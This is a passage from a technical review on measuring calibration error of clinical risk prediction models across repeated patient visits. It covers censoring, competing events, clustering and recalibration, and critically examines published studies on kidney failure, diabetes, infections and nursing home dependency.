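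The debiased estimator subtracts the chance variance from each squared gap, which makes the visits comparable on average but not equally precise. For a perfectly calibrated model in this example, the estimator's standard deviation is about 0.0004 at visit 1 and 0.002 at visit 4. Because the estimator uses squared gaps, 0.002 corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 percentage points, and there are too few patients at visit 4 to detect a smaller error reliably.

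### Several rows for the same patient

Each patient appears only once within a visit, so repeated measurements need special treatment only for pooled ECE and comparisons between visits. Maria's April and July predictions have overlapping horizons, so if she died the following March, her death would count as an event for both. Treating these as two independent outcomes would overstate how much information the data contain.

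In the extreme case, 250 patients make four visits each, and neither their predicted risks nor their outcomes change between visits. The pooled dataset has 1,000 rows, but each of its ten bins contains only 25 different patients. If risks are near 10%, the floor is 0.048, twice the 0.024 that an analyst would expect if they treated the rows as independent.

The remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling patients instead of visits. Each time the analyst draws Maria, all three of her rows enter the sample. Nasca and colleagues did this for their performance measures, which preserved the correlation between a patient's landmark times. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* (2026) also resamples patients and keeps the fitted model and its predictions fixed. Its result therefore reflects uncertainty about the evaluation, not about how the model would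 change with new training data.

The bootstrap counts chance error twice for any ECE, even when it resamples by patient. It works better for signed gaps, which have no upward bias. In the pooled example above, the signed gap (event rate minus mean predicted risk) was 0.10 at visit 1 and −0.10 at visit 4. A bootstrap interval for the difference of 0.20 would show whether calibration really changed between the visits.

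Splitting data for training and testing raises the same issue. In *Clinical risk prediction models and informative cluster size*, Coley, Walker and colleagues (2021) used 1.5 million outpatient mental health visits to predict suicide attempts within 90 days. When they assigned visits at random to training and testing, the same person could appear in both, and a random forest had an AUROC of 0.95 in testing but only 0.84 on later visits. When they split by person instead, the AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.87 in testing and 0.85 on later visits. They did not report calibration in this comparison, but a model that has partly memorised patients' outcomes would probably also look better calibrated than it is.

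Other researchers have kept all of a patient's visits in the same set. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death* describes a Swedish study that split about 541,000 visits by patient, with 100,964 patients for training and 25,241 for testing. Jensen and colleagues divided their patients at the first landmark time and kept the same division at the later ones. Some studies ignore the clustering of visits within patients, which *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, lists as a problem along with poorly defined prediction moments and horizons.

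Coley and colleagues also note that people who receive more care tend to be less healthy. A patient with 20 visits counts 20 times in pooled ECE, so the result may mostly describe patients who visit often. To give every patient the same weight, an analyst can draw one visit per patient at random, calculate ECE and repeat. Coley and colleagues tried a similar method for fitting models, but it did not improve performance. For evaluation, the choice depends on whether ECE should give equal weight to each prediction or to each patient.

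Patients may also be clustered by hospital. In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) studied the ovarian tumour model ADNEX in 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. After they merged the smallest hospitals, the share of malignant tumours still ranged from 16% to 72% between centres. Their methods estimate an overall calibration curve and a range within which a new centre's curve is expected to fall. Some hospitals may follow patients for longer than others, so a change in ECE at later visits could reflect a different mix of hospitals. A table of patients by hospital and visit would show whether the mix had changed.

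### Incomplete follow-up

Censoring means that observation ends before the analyst knows whether the event happened within the horizon. A patient may move away, or the dataset may end. Suppose a bin at one visit has 100 patients and the event is kidney failure within a year. Ten patients develop it in the first six months. At six months, 40 others leave the study. Of the remaining 50, five develop kidney failure by the end of the year.

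| How the analyst treats the 40 | Calculation | Event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as event-free | 15 / 100 | 0.15 |
| Removes them | 15 / 60 | 0.25 |
| Kaplan–Meier estimator | 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Censoring weights | (10 + 5 × 1.8) / 100 | 0.19 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the shares of patients who remain event-free in successive periods, counting only those under observation in each period. In the first half-year 90% remained event-free, and in the second 90% of those still observed did, so the estimated share event-free at one year is 81%. *DNAMite* (2024) describes comparing predictions with a Kaplan–Meier estimate in each bin as the standard approach. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014) used this approach to check cardiovascular risks predicted from health records.

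Inverse probability of censoring weighting gives the same answer here. At six months, 50 of the 90 event-free patients stayed, so each counts as 90/50, or 1.8, patients. The five later events count as nine, and the 45 patients who finished the year without kidney failure count as 81.

*Let the Experts Speak* (2025) gives a full formula for ECE with such weights. At each time horizon, it sorts patients into ten equal-count bins, calculates the weighted event rate in each, and averages the absolute gaps between predicted risk and event rate. It then averages the results over 100 horizons into a single summary. Like the weighted mean over visits, this average may hide a large error at the one horizon that matters to a doctor.

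Incorrect handling of censoring can look like a change in calibration across visits. All patients' records usually end on the same date, so later visits leave less time for follow-up. Suppose a model correctly predicts a risk of 0.19 at every visit, follow-up is complete at visit 1, and visit 4 has the censoring in the table. Counting the 40 censored patients as event-free would give a gap of 0 at visit 1 and 0.04 at visit 4.

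The weights also need to match the visit. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) estimates the probability of remaining uncensored among the patients still at risk at each landmark time, instead of reusing a curve from the start of the study. Its method assumes that censoring does not depend on patients' characteristics, which is false if, for instance, sicker patients are more likely to leave the study. A Kaplan–Meier estimate within each bin is somewhat more robust because it allows censoring to differ between bins, but it still assumes that patients who leave have the same risk as those in their bin who stay.

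Large weights are another problem. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* treats an evaluation as unavailable if the probability of remaining uncensored is below 0.05, the point at which one patient would count as 20. The simplest way to reduce censoring is to use only visits at least one full horizon before the end of the data. For a one-year risk, this excludes the last year of visits, and for a ten-year risk, it may exclude most of the dataset.

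Censoring also affects the remedies for small samples. A simulated floor should include the same censoring pattern as the real data, or it will be too low. The debiased estimator should subtract the variance of the Kaplan–Meier or weighted event rate, because the usual formula assumes that every outcome is known.

### Competing events

Suppose the 40 patients who left at six months had died. The Kaplan–Meier result of 0.19 would be too high, because it is calculated as if they could still have developed kidney failure. Fifteen of the 100 patients developed kidney failure, so the event rate is 0.15.

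Death is a competing event here, meaning that it prevents the event of interest. The Aalen–Johansen estimator is appropriate in this case. For each period, it multiplies the probability of the event in that period by the probability of reaching the period without either event, then adds up the results. In the example, 10% of patients developed kidney failure in the first half-year. Half of all patients entered the second half-year, and 10% of those developed it, so the total is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.15. Maria's risk of death from any cause has no competing event.

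If a model and its evaluation both ignore competing deaths, the model can appear well calibrated even when it overestimates risk. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events*, tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, more of them had died without kidney failure (3,357) than had developed it (2,764). The five-year predictions appeared excellently calibrated against Kaplan–Meier estimates, which ignored these competing deaths. Once the researchers accounted for the deaths, the predictions were almost ten percentage points too high on average. In the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the mean predicted risk was 81%, but only 58% developed kidney failure. The Kaplan–Meier estimates of the five-year probabilities of kidney failure, death and neither also added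 up to 120%, when they should total 100%.

The two-year predictions changed much less. *Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure* found a similar pattern, in which a standard Cox model's predictions exceeded the observed risks only beyond two years. Competing events therefore matter most for long horizons, and they may matter more at later visits if patients are older or sicker by then. In the lung cancer data of Fries and colleagues, a landmark model that ignored competing deaths predicted risks of a second lung cancer 1.5 to 5.3 times as high as those from a model that accounted for them.

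Calibration measures designed for a single event can also mislead. Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026), in *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, applied two of them to the Aalen–Johansen estimator in a breast cancer dataset. The estimator should have appeared well calibrated, because its average risks approach the true population rates as the sample grows. One measure suggested good calibration for deaths from breast cancer but not for other deaths, and the other wrongly indicated poor calibration for both. One of the replacements they propose compares the average predicted risk of each event with its population rate at every time point. This tests only mean calibration, so it can complement a binned ECE but not replace it.

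To estimate smooth calibration curves or slopes, researchers often use pseudo-observations, as Jensen and colleagues did. A patient's pseudo-observation is n times the estimated event rate for all n patients, minus (n − 1) times the estimate without that patient. It replaces a censored patient's unknown outcome, and it accounts for deaths if the underlying estimate does.

### Irregular visits and patients who do not return

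Visit 4 may take place nine months after diagnosis for one patient and three years after diagnosis for another, so grouping predictions by visit number mixes these patients. Grouping by time since diagnosis avoids this, but a patient may then have no visits or several in a given period. If there are several, choosing one by a fixed rule, such as the first in the period, keeps one row per patient for that period.

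An alternative is to evaluate all patients at fixed times, such as every three months, using the latest information available. This includes patients who had no appointment, whose test results may be out of date. Evaluating at actual visits instead limits the analysis to predictions that a clinician would have seen. *Dynamic Risk Prediction Triggered by Intermediate Events Using Survival Tree Ensembles* (2020) allows the landmark time to be fixed or to differ between patients, such as the moment when a complication occurs.

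Time since a patient's follow-up began may have little clinical meaning. Yao and colleagues note that the number of months since the operation is clinically meaningful for kidney transplant patients. But in a study of people who already had chronic kidney disease when they enrolled, time since enrolment is arbitrary, and a patient at another hospital has no enrolment date. They suggest organising the model by a marker of disease severity instead. An analyst could likewise report ECE by stage of kidney disease, alongside or instead of visit number.

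Patients who return are also a selected group. By visit 4, some of the original patients have had the event, others have left the study, and others are alive but did not attend. Yao and colleagues note that patients still at risk differ systematically from those who had the event early. Patients who reach visit 4 are still the right group for judging the model's visit 4 predictions, because the model makes those predictions only for them. The selection is therefore not in itself a flaw in the per-visit ECE.

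The result may not apply to patients who missed the visit. Suppose 500 patients are still event-free at visit 4, and the model would predict a 20% risk for each of them. The event rate is 20% among the 300 who attend and 35% among the 200 who miss the visit. ECE is 0 among those who attend, but it would be 0.06 among all 500. If the absent patients' later outcomes are available, for example from a death registry, the analyst can calculate ECE for both groups, attendees and all 500. Otherwise, giving more weight to attending patients who resemble the absent ones can help, but only as far as the recorded characteristics explain who attends. Yao and colleagues assume that the timing of visits carries no information about the patient, which is often doubtful in routine care, where doctors see sicker patients more frequently.

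Recalculating ECE at visit 1 using only the patients who later reached visit 4 introduces bias, so it is not a valid way to remove the effect of selection. If visit 4 takes place nine months after visit 1, nobody in this group can have died in those nine months, and even a perfect model would appear to overestimate their one-year risk of death. Comparing the visit 1 characteristics of patients who later returned with those of patients who did not avoids this problem.

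### A stepwise procedure

1. Choose the horizon, the definition of a visit and the bins before looking at the outcomes. Use the same bin boundaries at every visit if pooled ECE is to be compared with the per-visit values.
2. If the model was developed on the same dataset, test it only on patients who contributed no visits to its development.
3. For each visit, list the patients who are under observation and event-free, with one row per patient. Count how many of the original patients are missing because of the event, a competing event, the end of follow-up or non-attendance.
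4. Calculate each predicted risk from information dated no later than the visit.
5. Estimate the event rate in each bin. A simple proportion is enough if every patient was followed for the full horizon or until an event. Otherwise use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, or the Aalen–Johansen estimator if there are competing events.
6. Calculate ECEᵥ and the signed difference between the event rate and the mean predicted risk, and draw a calibration plot for the visit.
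7. Simulate the floor for each visit, or calculate the debiased estimate. If a visit falls well short of the 100 events and 100 non-events that *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites as a suggested minimum, combine it with a neighbouring one or use fewer bins.
8. To compare visits, resample patients with all their rows and calculate the change in the signed gaps in each sample.
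9. Report the number of patients, the number of events, ECEᵥ and its floor for every visit. Add pooled, patient-weighted or worst-visit ECE only next to these figures, and state which one it is.

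## What studies have found across visits and prediction horizons

Little published evidence shows how ECE changes from one visit to the next. Four searches of medical and preprint databases found no study that reports ECE at two or more visits, though the searches were not exhaustive and such a study may exist. The closest result is a single ECE from one month into a psoriasis programme.

Other studies address the question less directly. Some follow a model across visits but measure calibration with slopes or Brier scores. Others report ECE but vary either the prediction horizon or the time since the model last received new information about the patient.

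### Bloodstream infections, day by day

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, predicted bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes placed in a large vein. They used 30,862 catheter episodes from a Belgian hospital in 2012 and 2013. Each day from the start of an episode to day 30 was a landmark time, and the horizon was always the next seven days, so only the visit varied. The hospital recorded every patient until discharge or death, so there was no censoring. Only 404 episodes (1.31%) had an infection in the first seven days.

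Most of the models were "supermodels", which use nearly the same coefficients on every day. The researchers trained them on two thirds of admissions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 100 such splits. Before day 7, every supermodel had a calibration slope above 1, so its predictions were too close to the average risk. At later landmarks the slopes were below 1, so the predictions were too extreme. Calibration plots for one supermodel show that it underestimated risks between 2% and 7% in the early days and overestimated risks above 5% later.

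A predicted risk of 6% was too low at first and too high later, so pooling all the days into one ECE would cancel part of the error. Calculating ECE separately for each day would avoid this, but the values would probably be small because so few patients had an infection.

By contrast, the ratio of observed to expected infections, which measures whether predicted risks are right on average, stayed stable in two supermodels that treat discharge and death as competing events but worsened after day 14 in the two logistic ones. A model can therefore be right on average on a given day and still predict risks that are too spread out.

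The results are much less certain for the last days than for the first days. Only 872 episodes were still at risk after day 30. If 2% of these episodes led to an infection within a week, a test set with a third of them would contain about six infections. Repeating the split 100 times does not add patients. Neighbouring days also share most of their patients, so a long run of slopes below 1 is weaker evidence than the number of days suggests.

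Having few patients also affects model fitting. Gao and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each day, and its calibration slope was below 1 at every landmark, which suggests overfitting. From day 14, its results diverged from those of the other models. *Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-event Data* reports a similar pattern using repeated CD4 counts, a measure of immune cells. One of the more complex models ranked patients best at months 7 to 9, but a simpler one generally did better at month 12, possibly because fewer patients remained.

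*Comparison of static and dynamic random forests models for EHR data* (2024), a companion to the bloodstream infection study, gives intervals for each landmark. One random forest had a slope of 0.938 on day 0 (interval 0.871 to 1.015) and 1.033 on day 1 (0.941 to 1.111). The intervals overlap and both include 1, so the apparent change between the two days may be due to chance.

### Yearly predictions in the Diabetes Prevention Program

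In *Dynamic risk prediction for diabetes using biomarker change measurements*, Parast, Mathews and Friedberg (2019) examined whether updating a model improves its predictions at later visits. They used data from 2,057 participants who took either a placebo or metformin in the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial in adults at high risk of type 2 diabetes. They predicted diabetes over a two-year horizon at the start of the trial and again one, two and three years later.

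The study compared a static approach with a dynamic one. The static approach fitted a single model at the start and applied it to each participant's latest blood results. The dynamic approach fitted a new model each year to the people who still did not have diabetes, and included the change in their blood results since the start.

The table shows results for the placebo group. The reference column gives the approximate Brier score from predicting the same event rate for everyone, calculated from the reported numbers of people and diagnoses.

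| Years since start | People without diabetes | Diabetes within two years | Reference Brier score | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,030 | 182 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 866 | 159 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 748 | 105 | 0.121 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 638 | 73 | 0.101 | 0.167 | 0.099 |

By year 3, the dynamic model's score was 0.068 lower (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.083), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two models ranked people about equally well (AUROCs of 0.682 and 0.678), so most of the difference must come from the size of the predicted risks.

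But the comparison puts the static model at a disadvantage. At year 3 it still gave the risk of diabetes within five years of the start of the trial, while the outcome was diabetes in the following two years. It did not account for the three years the person had already spent without diabetes. This mismatch grows each year, so some of the widening gap would appear even if the original model were perfect. Parast and colleagues point out that a simple calculation can convert the static model's output into the correct two-year risk, but they did not use it. They write that patients currently tend to receive the uncorrected figure.

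Other results from the study confirm that the static risks were too high. At year 3, the dynamic model predicted a lower risk than the static model for 98.6% of the placebo participants who later developed diabetes and 99.6% of those who did not. If the dynamic predictions were about right, a Brier score difference of 0.068 means the two models' predictions typically differed by 26 percentage points.

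With a gap that large, a test set of about 210 people should produce a Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic of roughly 50 or more, but the reported value for the static model is 11.03. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the exact size of the static model's error is doubtful.

The dynamic model's Brier score fell from 0.130 to 0.099, but diabetes also became less common among the people who remained, which lowers the score even without better calibration. The model's advantage over the reference shrank from about 11% to 2% in the placebo group and grew from less than 1% to about 7% in the metformin group. Discrimination changed in the same directions, with the AUROC falling from 0.728 to 0.682 on placebo and rising from 0.663 to 0.752 on metformin. The Brier scores therefore do not clearly show whether the dynamic model's calibration improved or worsened over the three years.

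### One ECE, one month after the start

*Longitudinal DLQI trajectory patterns and early risk updating in telepharmacy-monitored psoriasis* predicts which of 143 patients will be in remission after six months. A model that used only a quality-of-life score from the start of the programme had a Brier score of 0.241. Using the month-1 quality-of-life score instead lowered the Brier score to 0.207. The month-1 model had an ECE of 0.021 and a calibration slope of 1.04, but there is no ECE for the first model to compare it with.

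An ECE of 0.021 is surprisingly low for 143 patients. If about half of them reached remission, as the Brier scores suggest, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.033 with all patients in a single bin, and about 0.106 with ten bins. The researchers repeatedly split the same patients into training and test sets. If they combined the predictions from all the splits, the average prediction would almost automatically match the overall remission rate, and ECE would be lower than in new patients. The result is compatible with good calibration at month 1 but is weak evidence for it.

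### Kidney failure by visit and by horizon

The kidney failure study by Jensen and colleagues varies both the landmark time and the prediction horizon, so it can separate their effects. They followed 708,435 American veterans with newly diagnosed diabetes, of whom 8,955 developed kidney failure. They fitted a separate model at each landmark time. The table gives the slopes of their calibration plots, and they interpret a slope above 1 as a sign that the predicted risks may be too low.

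| Years since diabetes diagnosis | 1-year horizon | 5-year horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.02 |

The calibration slope is closest to 1 at the ten-year horizon for every landmark time. At the five-year horizon it improves slightly with each landmark time, while at the one-year horizon it improves and then worsens. The slope therefore does not worsen steadily with later landmark times or longer horizons. Because the team re-estimated the baseline risk for each horizon, the table does not show how a model would perform without that adjustment.

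ECE could still be higher at the longer horizons. Suppose the observed risk equals the slope times the predicted risk. At the first landmark time, 0.103% of patients develop kidney failure within one year, and a slope of 1.44 implies an average gap of about 0.03 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Within ten years, 1.20% develop it, and a slope of 1.13 implies a gap of about 0.14 points. ECE would be more than four times as high at ten years, although the predictions would be 12% too low, compared with 31% at one year. For a rare event, ECE may rise with the horizon only because more events have had time to happen.

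The Brier score has the same problem, and here it also conflicts with the model's other results. It rises from 0.001 for the one-year horizon at the first landmark time to 0.080 for the ten-year horizon at the last. Predicting the event rate for everyone would score about 0.026 in the latter case, so the model appears to be three times as bad as that simple prediction, despite its slope of 1.02 and AUROC of 0.856. Two older equations that Jensen and colleagues tested also scored at least 0.083 there, so the cause may be how the evaluation handled censoring or competing deaths.

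Jensen and colleagues then tested their models on 13,223 patients from another American research programme. At the one-year horizon, the slopes were 0.415, 1.14 and 1.35 at the three landmark times. Chance could explain much of the difference because there were so few events. The one-year event rate of 0.18% implies only about 24 events at the first landmark time, and there were fewer than 12 at the second.

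### Longer horizons in nursing homes

The clearest rise in ECE comes from a study that varies the prediction horizon, *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026). It tested models that predict whether a nursing home resident will need help with nine everyday activities, such as bathing, eating and walking. The developers had trained the models on American veterans, 97% of them men. The new data covered more than eight million assessments of 843,836 nursing home residents, most of them women.

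The tool has a separate model for each activity at each of four times: the day of the assessment, and three, six and twelve months later. "Evaluation" models are for residents with no earlier assessment on record and use only demographic details and diagnoses. "Re-evaluation" models also use the resident's most recent earlier assessment. Ngana and colleagues applied all of them without recalibration. Each figure in the table is an average over the nine activities.

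| Time predicted | Evaluation ECE | Evaluation Brier score | Re-evaluation ECE | Re-evaluation Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current status | 0.233 | 0.208 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| 3 months | 0.257 | 0.223 | 0.058 | 0.064 |
| 6 months | 0.335 | 0.266 | 0.092 | 0.071 |
| 12 months | 0.363 | 0.282 | 0.128 | 0.082 |

ECE rises at every step in both kinds of model. Sampling error cannot explain these increases, because a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of at most 0.004 even with only 100,000 independent assessments in ten equal-count bins.

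Ngana and colleagues nevertheless write that predicted and observed probabilities "generally remained reasonably close to the diagonal reference line". They describe both the curves and ECE as comparisons across groups of similar predictions. If both use the same groups, an ECE of 0.363 means the points on the curve are on average 36 percentage points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of assessments in each group.

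Most of the points could still be close to the diagonal if they represented few assessments. If "close" means within five percentage points and every other point were 50 percentage points away, those distant points would have to contain about 70% of the assessments. Even if they were 100 percentage points away, the largest gap possible, they would have to contain a third. The curve can still look good because a point for 100 assessments is as visible as a point for a million.

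The study's other results support the high ECE. At twelve months, with a threshold of 50%, the evaluation models' precision (the share of flagged cases that were correct) averaged 0.892 and their recall (sensitivity) averaged 0.344. Together with the average accuracy of 0.488, these figures imply that about 73% of the assessments involved dependency, but that the models gave a risk of 50% or more in only 28%. Among the assessments with a predicted risk below 50%, roughly two thirds involved dependency. These percentages are approximate because they combine averages over nine activities, but they show that the models greatly underestimated the risk.

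The underestimation grew with the horizon. Of every 100 assessments with dependency, the evaluation models gave about 72 a risk of at least 50% when predicting current status, but only 39 when predicting twelve months ahead. The implied rate of dependency hardly changed, from about 70% to 73%, so unlike in the kidney failure example, a rising event rate does not explain the higher ECE.

The figures for the re-evaluation models are less reliable. At three months their average accuracy was 0.731, so 26.9% of their classifications were wrong. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong classification means that the prediction was at least 0.5 away from the outcome, so its squared error is at least 0.25. The Brier score is the mean squared error, so it must be at least 0.067 even if every correct prediction was completely certain, but the reported value is 0.064. Either at least one of the two figures is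 wrong, or they come from different sets of assessments. The reported rise in ECE from 0.033 to 0.128 may be real, but it needs to be checked against the underlying data.

The residents also differ between horizons. An assessment counted towards the twelve-month result only if the resident was assessed again at twelve months, so that result excludes people who had died or left the nursing home by then. Calculating all four ECEs from only the assessments that have all four outcomes would show how much this affects the comparison.

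### Forecasts without new information

*Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) varies how far ahead a model predicts. The model is a neural network that summarises a hospital patient's condition and predicts how it will change over the next six hours, given the patient's medication. It then uses this prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, and so on for up to ten steps, or 60 hours. At each step, a simple classifier uses the predicted condition to estimate the risk of an outcome such as transfer to intensive care.

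ECE generally rises with the number of steps, even though the researchers recalibrated the classifiers on separate patients. They calculate ECE by comparing predicted risks with event rates, and show the trend in a graph but don't give the values in the text. They attribute the increase to errors that build up as the network moves further from the last real observation. Having fewer patients at later steps might also contribute, since patients leave the analysis once they have had the outcome or are no longer at risk.

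With each step, the information about the patient gets older while the definition of the outcome stays the same. For Maria, this would mean estimating her July risk from a January forecast of her condition, without her July blood tests. A step therefore differs from a longer horizon, which changes the outcome's definition, and from a real visit, which supplies new measurements. The rise in ECE over ten steps does not imply that predictions get worse over ten visits, and is better evidence for the value of new measurements.

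Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, used records from 2,039 participants in a long-running North American study to forecast disease progression at ten future visits, six months apart. They report an ECE of 0.095 for normal cognition (0.096 elsewhere in the paper), 0.040 for mild cognitive impairment and 0.034 for dementia. None of these values is for a particular visit or forecast step, so we can't tell from them whether calibration gets worse over the five years.

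The model underestimated the chance of remaining cognitively normal. When it gave a 20–30% chance, a much higher share of people remained normal. The difference between 0.040 and 0.034 is too small to interpret with 874 patient visits in the test data.

Among people with mild cognitive impairment, the median time to dementia in the generated forecasts was two years, whereas Hariharan and colleagues cite three to five years from earlier research. This difference raises concern about the longer forecasts, because a model that predicts progression to dementia too early will overestimate risk at some horizons. Calculating a separate ECE for each of the ten forecast visits, using the same data, would measure the size of that error at each horizon.

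### Does calibration error grow?

Calibration did not consistently get worse at later visits in these studies. In the bloodstream infection study the error changed direction, and in the kidney failure study the slopes were often better at later landmark times. The dynamic diabetes model shows no clear trend. The British cardiovascular model overpredicted risk more at later prediction dates, but disease rates were falling over the same years. The studies also test different things. The diabetes and kidney failure researchers fitted a new model at each landmark time, which can correct errors that a single model would carry forward.

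The evidence that ECE rises with the prediction horizon is stronger, but it comes mainly from the nursing home study. That study used a separate model for each horizon, in a population very different from the one in which the models were developed. It doesn't report ECE for the original population, so we can't tell whether ECE also rose with the horizon there. In the Swedish kidney study, five-year predictions were also much further from the observed risks than two-year predictions once the researchers accounted for competing deaths. Calibration slopes in the American kidney failure study showed the opposite pattern, although ECE might still rise there because the event becomes more common at longer horizons.

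Sampling error matters most in studies with few events. It could explain much of the variation in the one-year kidney failure slopes in the smaller cohort and some of the changes late in the catheter episodes. It cannot explain the rise in the nursing home evaluation models or the large difference between the static and dynamic diabetes models.

These studies cannot replace an evaluation of the model that doctors use for a patient like Maria. A low ECE in January does not establish that the model will be well calibrated in July, but there is also no good reason to assume that its error will have grown.

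## Why calibration changes and what recalibration repairs

A calibration plot shows where predicted and observed risks differ, but it does not identify the cause. Fewer patients may be having the event, different patients may be attending, a hospital may have changed how it records data, or doctors may have acted on the predictions. Correcting the model helps in some of these cases and does harm in others.

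### A changed event rate

If care improves for everyone, observed risks fall at every level of predicted risk. The calibration curve drops below the diagonal, the calibration intercept becomes negative, and the slope stays close to 1.

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, found this pattern in 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. They repeatedly fitted a mortality model to earlier admissions and tested it on the next group. The calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19, and discrimination did not decline. But among patients admitted from late 2016, the model predicted 44.4% mortality and 40.5% died, so ECE was at least 0.039. The association with death had also changed for 15 of the model's 37 characteristics, but these changes partly offset one another.

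*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in English patients with COPD. A model based on diagnoses from 2004 to 2012 predicted that 24% of 10,907 later patients would die within five years, but 21% did. The calibration slope was 0.99. The model overestimated deaths by 5.8 percentage points in London and by almost nothing in the North East, but the North East had only 235 patients, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include the national error.

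### Different patients at later visits

A change in the mix of patients can alter ECE without changing the calibration curve. Suppose a model is correct for patients with a predicted risk of 10%, but those with a predicted risk of 40% have an event rate of 30%. If 20% of patients are in the higher-risk group, ECE is 0.02. If half of the patients at a later visit are in that group, ECE is 0.05, although the calibration error within each group is the same.

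A perfectly calibrated model can stay calibrated when the case mix changes. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves this for models that predict an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. If only the mix of ages and cholesterol levels changes, patients with the same values still have the same risk, so the model remains calibrated. Its discrimination usually changes, however, because the patients become more or less alike.

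The reverse holds for many diagnostic models, which infer a disease from its effects. If the disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms, the model loses calibration but still discriminates equally well. When prevalence rises from 20% to 50%, the odds of disease quadruple for every set of symptoms, so a predicted risk of 10% should become 31%. This looks like a changed event rate on the calibration plot.

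Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As expected, discrimination varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic and the comparison did not cover calibration. The theory also assumes that the patients differ only in characteristics the model uses. If frail patients stop attending and the model has no measure of frailty, the event rate at a given predicted risk falls among those who still attend, which shifts the calibration curve.

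### Changed measurement or coding

If a hospital stops recording half of all events, the observed rate falls from 10% to 5% in one bin and from 40% to 20% in another. On the plot, the model appears to overestimate risk, although the patients' health has not changed. More thorough testing has the opposite effect. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in later patients, possibly because doctors had begun taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six.

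A change in how doctors record a predictor affects only some patients. The same prostate model was built from a trial that asked every man about his family history. In practice, doctors often note only striking cases, such as a close relative with aggressive cancer at a young age. Men with a recorded family history are therefore at higher risk than those in the trial, and the model underestimates their risk. If these men are a small share of each bin, the overall calibration curve may hardly change.

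### Treatment begun after a prediction

Suppose Maria's doctors change her treatment because of her 35% predicted risk in April, and the change lowers the risk of patients like her to 20%. Of 100 such patients, about 20 die within the year instead of 35. The plot for the April visit shows an overestimate of 15 percentage points, even though the prediction was correct for the care these patients would otherwise have received.

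This error often begins at the decision threshold. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a predicted risk of 20% and half have 40%, and both predictions are correct without treatment. Doctors treat everyone above 30%, which halves their risk. Both groups then have an event rate of 20%, so the calibration curve is on the diagonal for the untreated group and 20 percentage points under it for the treated group, giving an ECE of 0.10. If an analyst lowers the 40% predictions to 20% to match the observed rate, doctors who follow the model will stop treating those patients, and 40% of them will have the event.

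Treatment can also distort the next prediction. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* illustrates this with an invented 65-year-old woman, Jane, whose systolic blood pressure is 140. A model that includes the effect of blood pressure drugs, estimated from trials, puts her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them. Three months after she starts them, her blood pressure is 120 and the model returns 11.1%. This counts the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and once for the lower blood pressure. The proposed remedy is to keep using her blood pressure from before treatment, which gives 13.0% at both visits.

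### How a harmful model can look well calibrated

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it begins to reserve radiotherapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

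The table adds invented numbers for two groups of equal size. Risks are of death within six months.

| | Slow-growing: predicted / observed | Fast-growing: predicted / observed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model is used | 30% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| After it guides treatment | 30% / 30% | 50% / 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After recalibration | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.70 |

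Discrimination improves because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse. The change first appears as miscalibration, which is the only warning, and recalibration removes it. The model then passes every calibration check while the hospital keeps withholding a useful treatment. A model that had wrongly predicted 70% from the start would reach the same state without recalibration, because using it would make the prediction come true.

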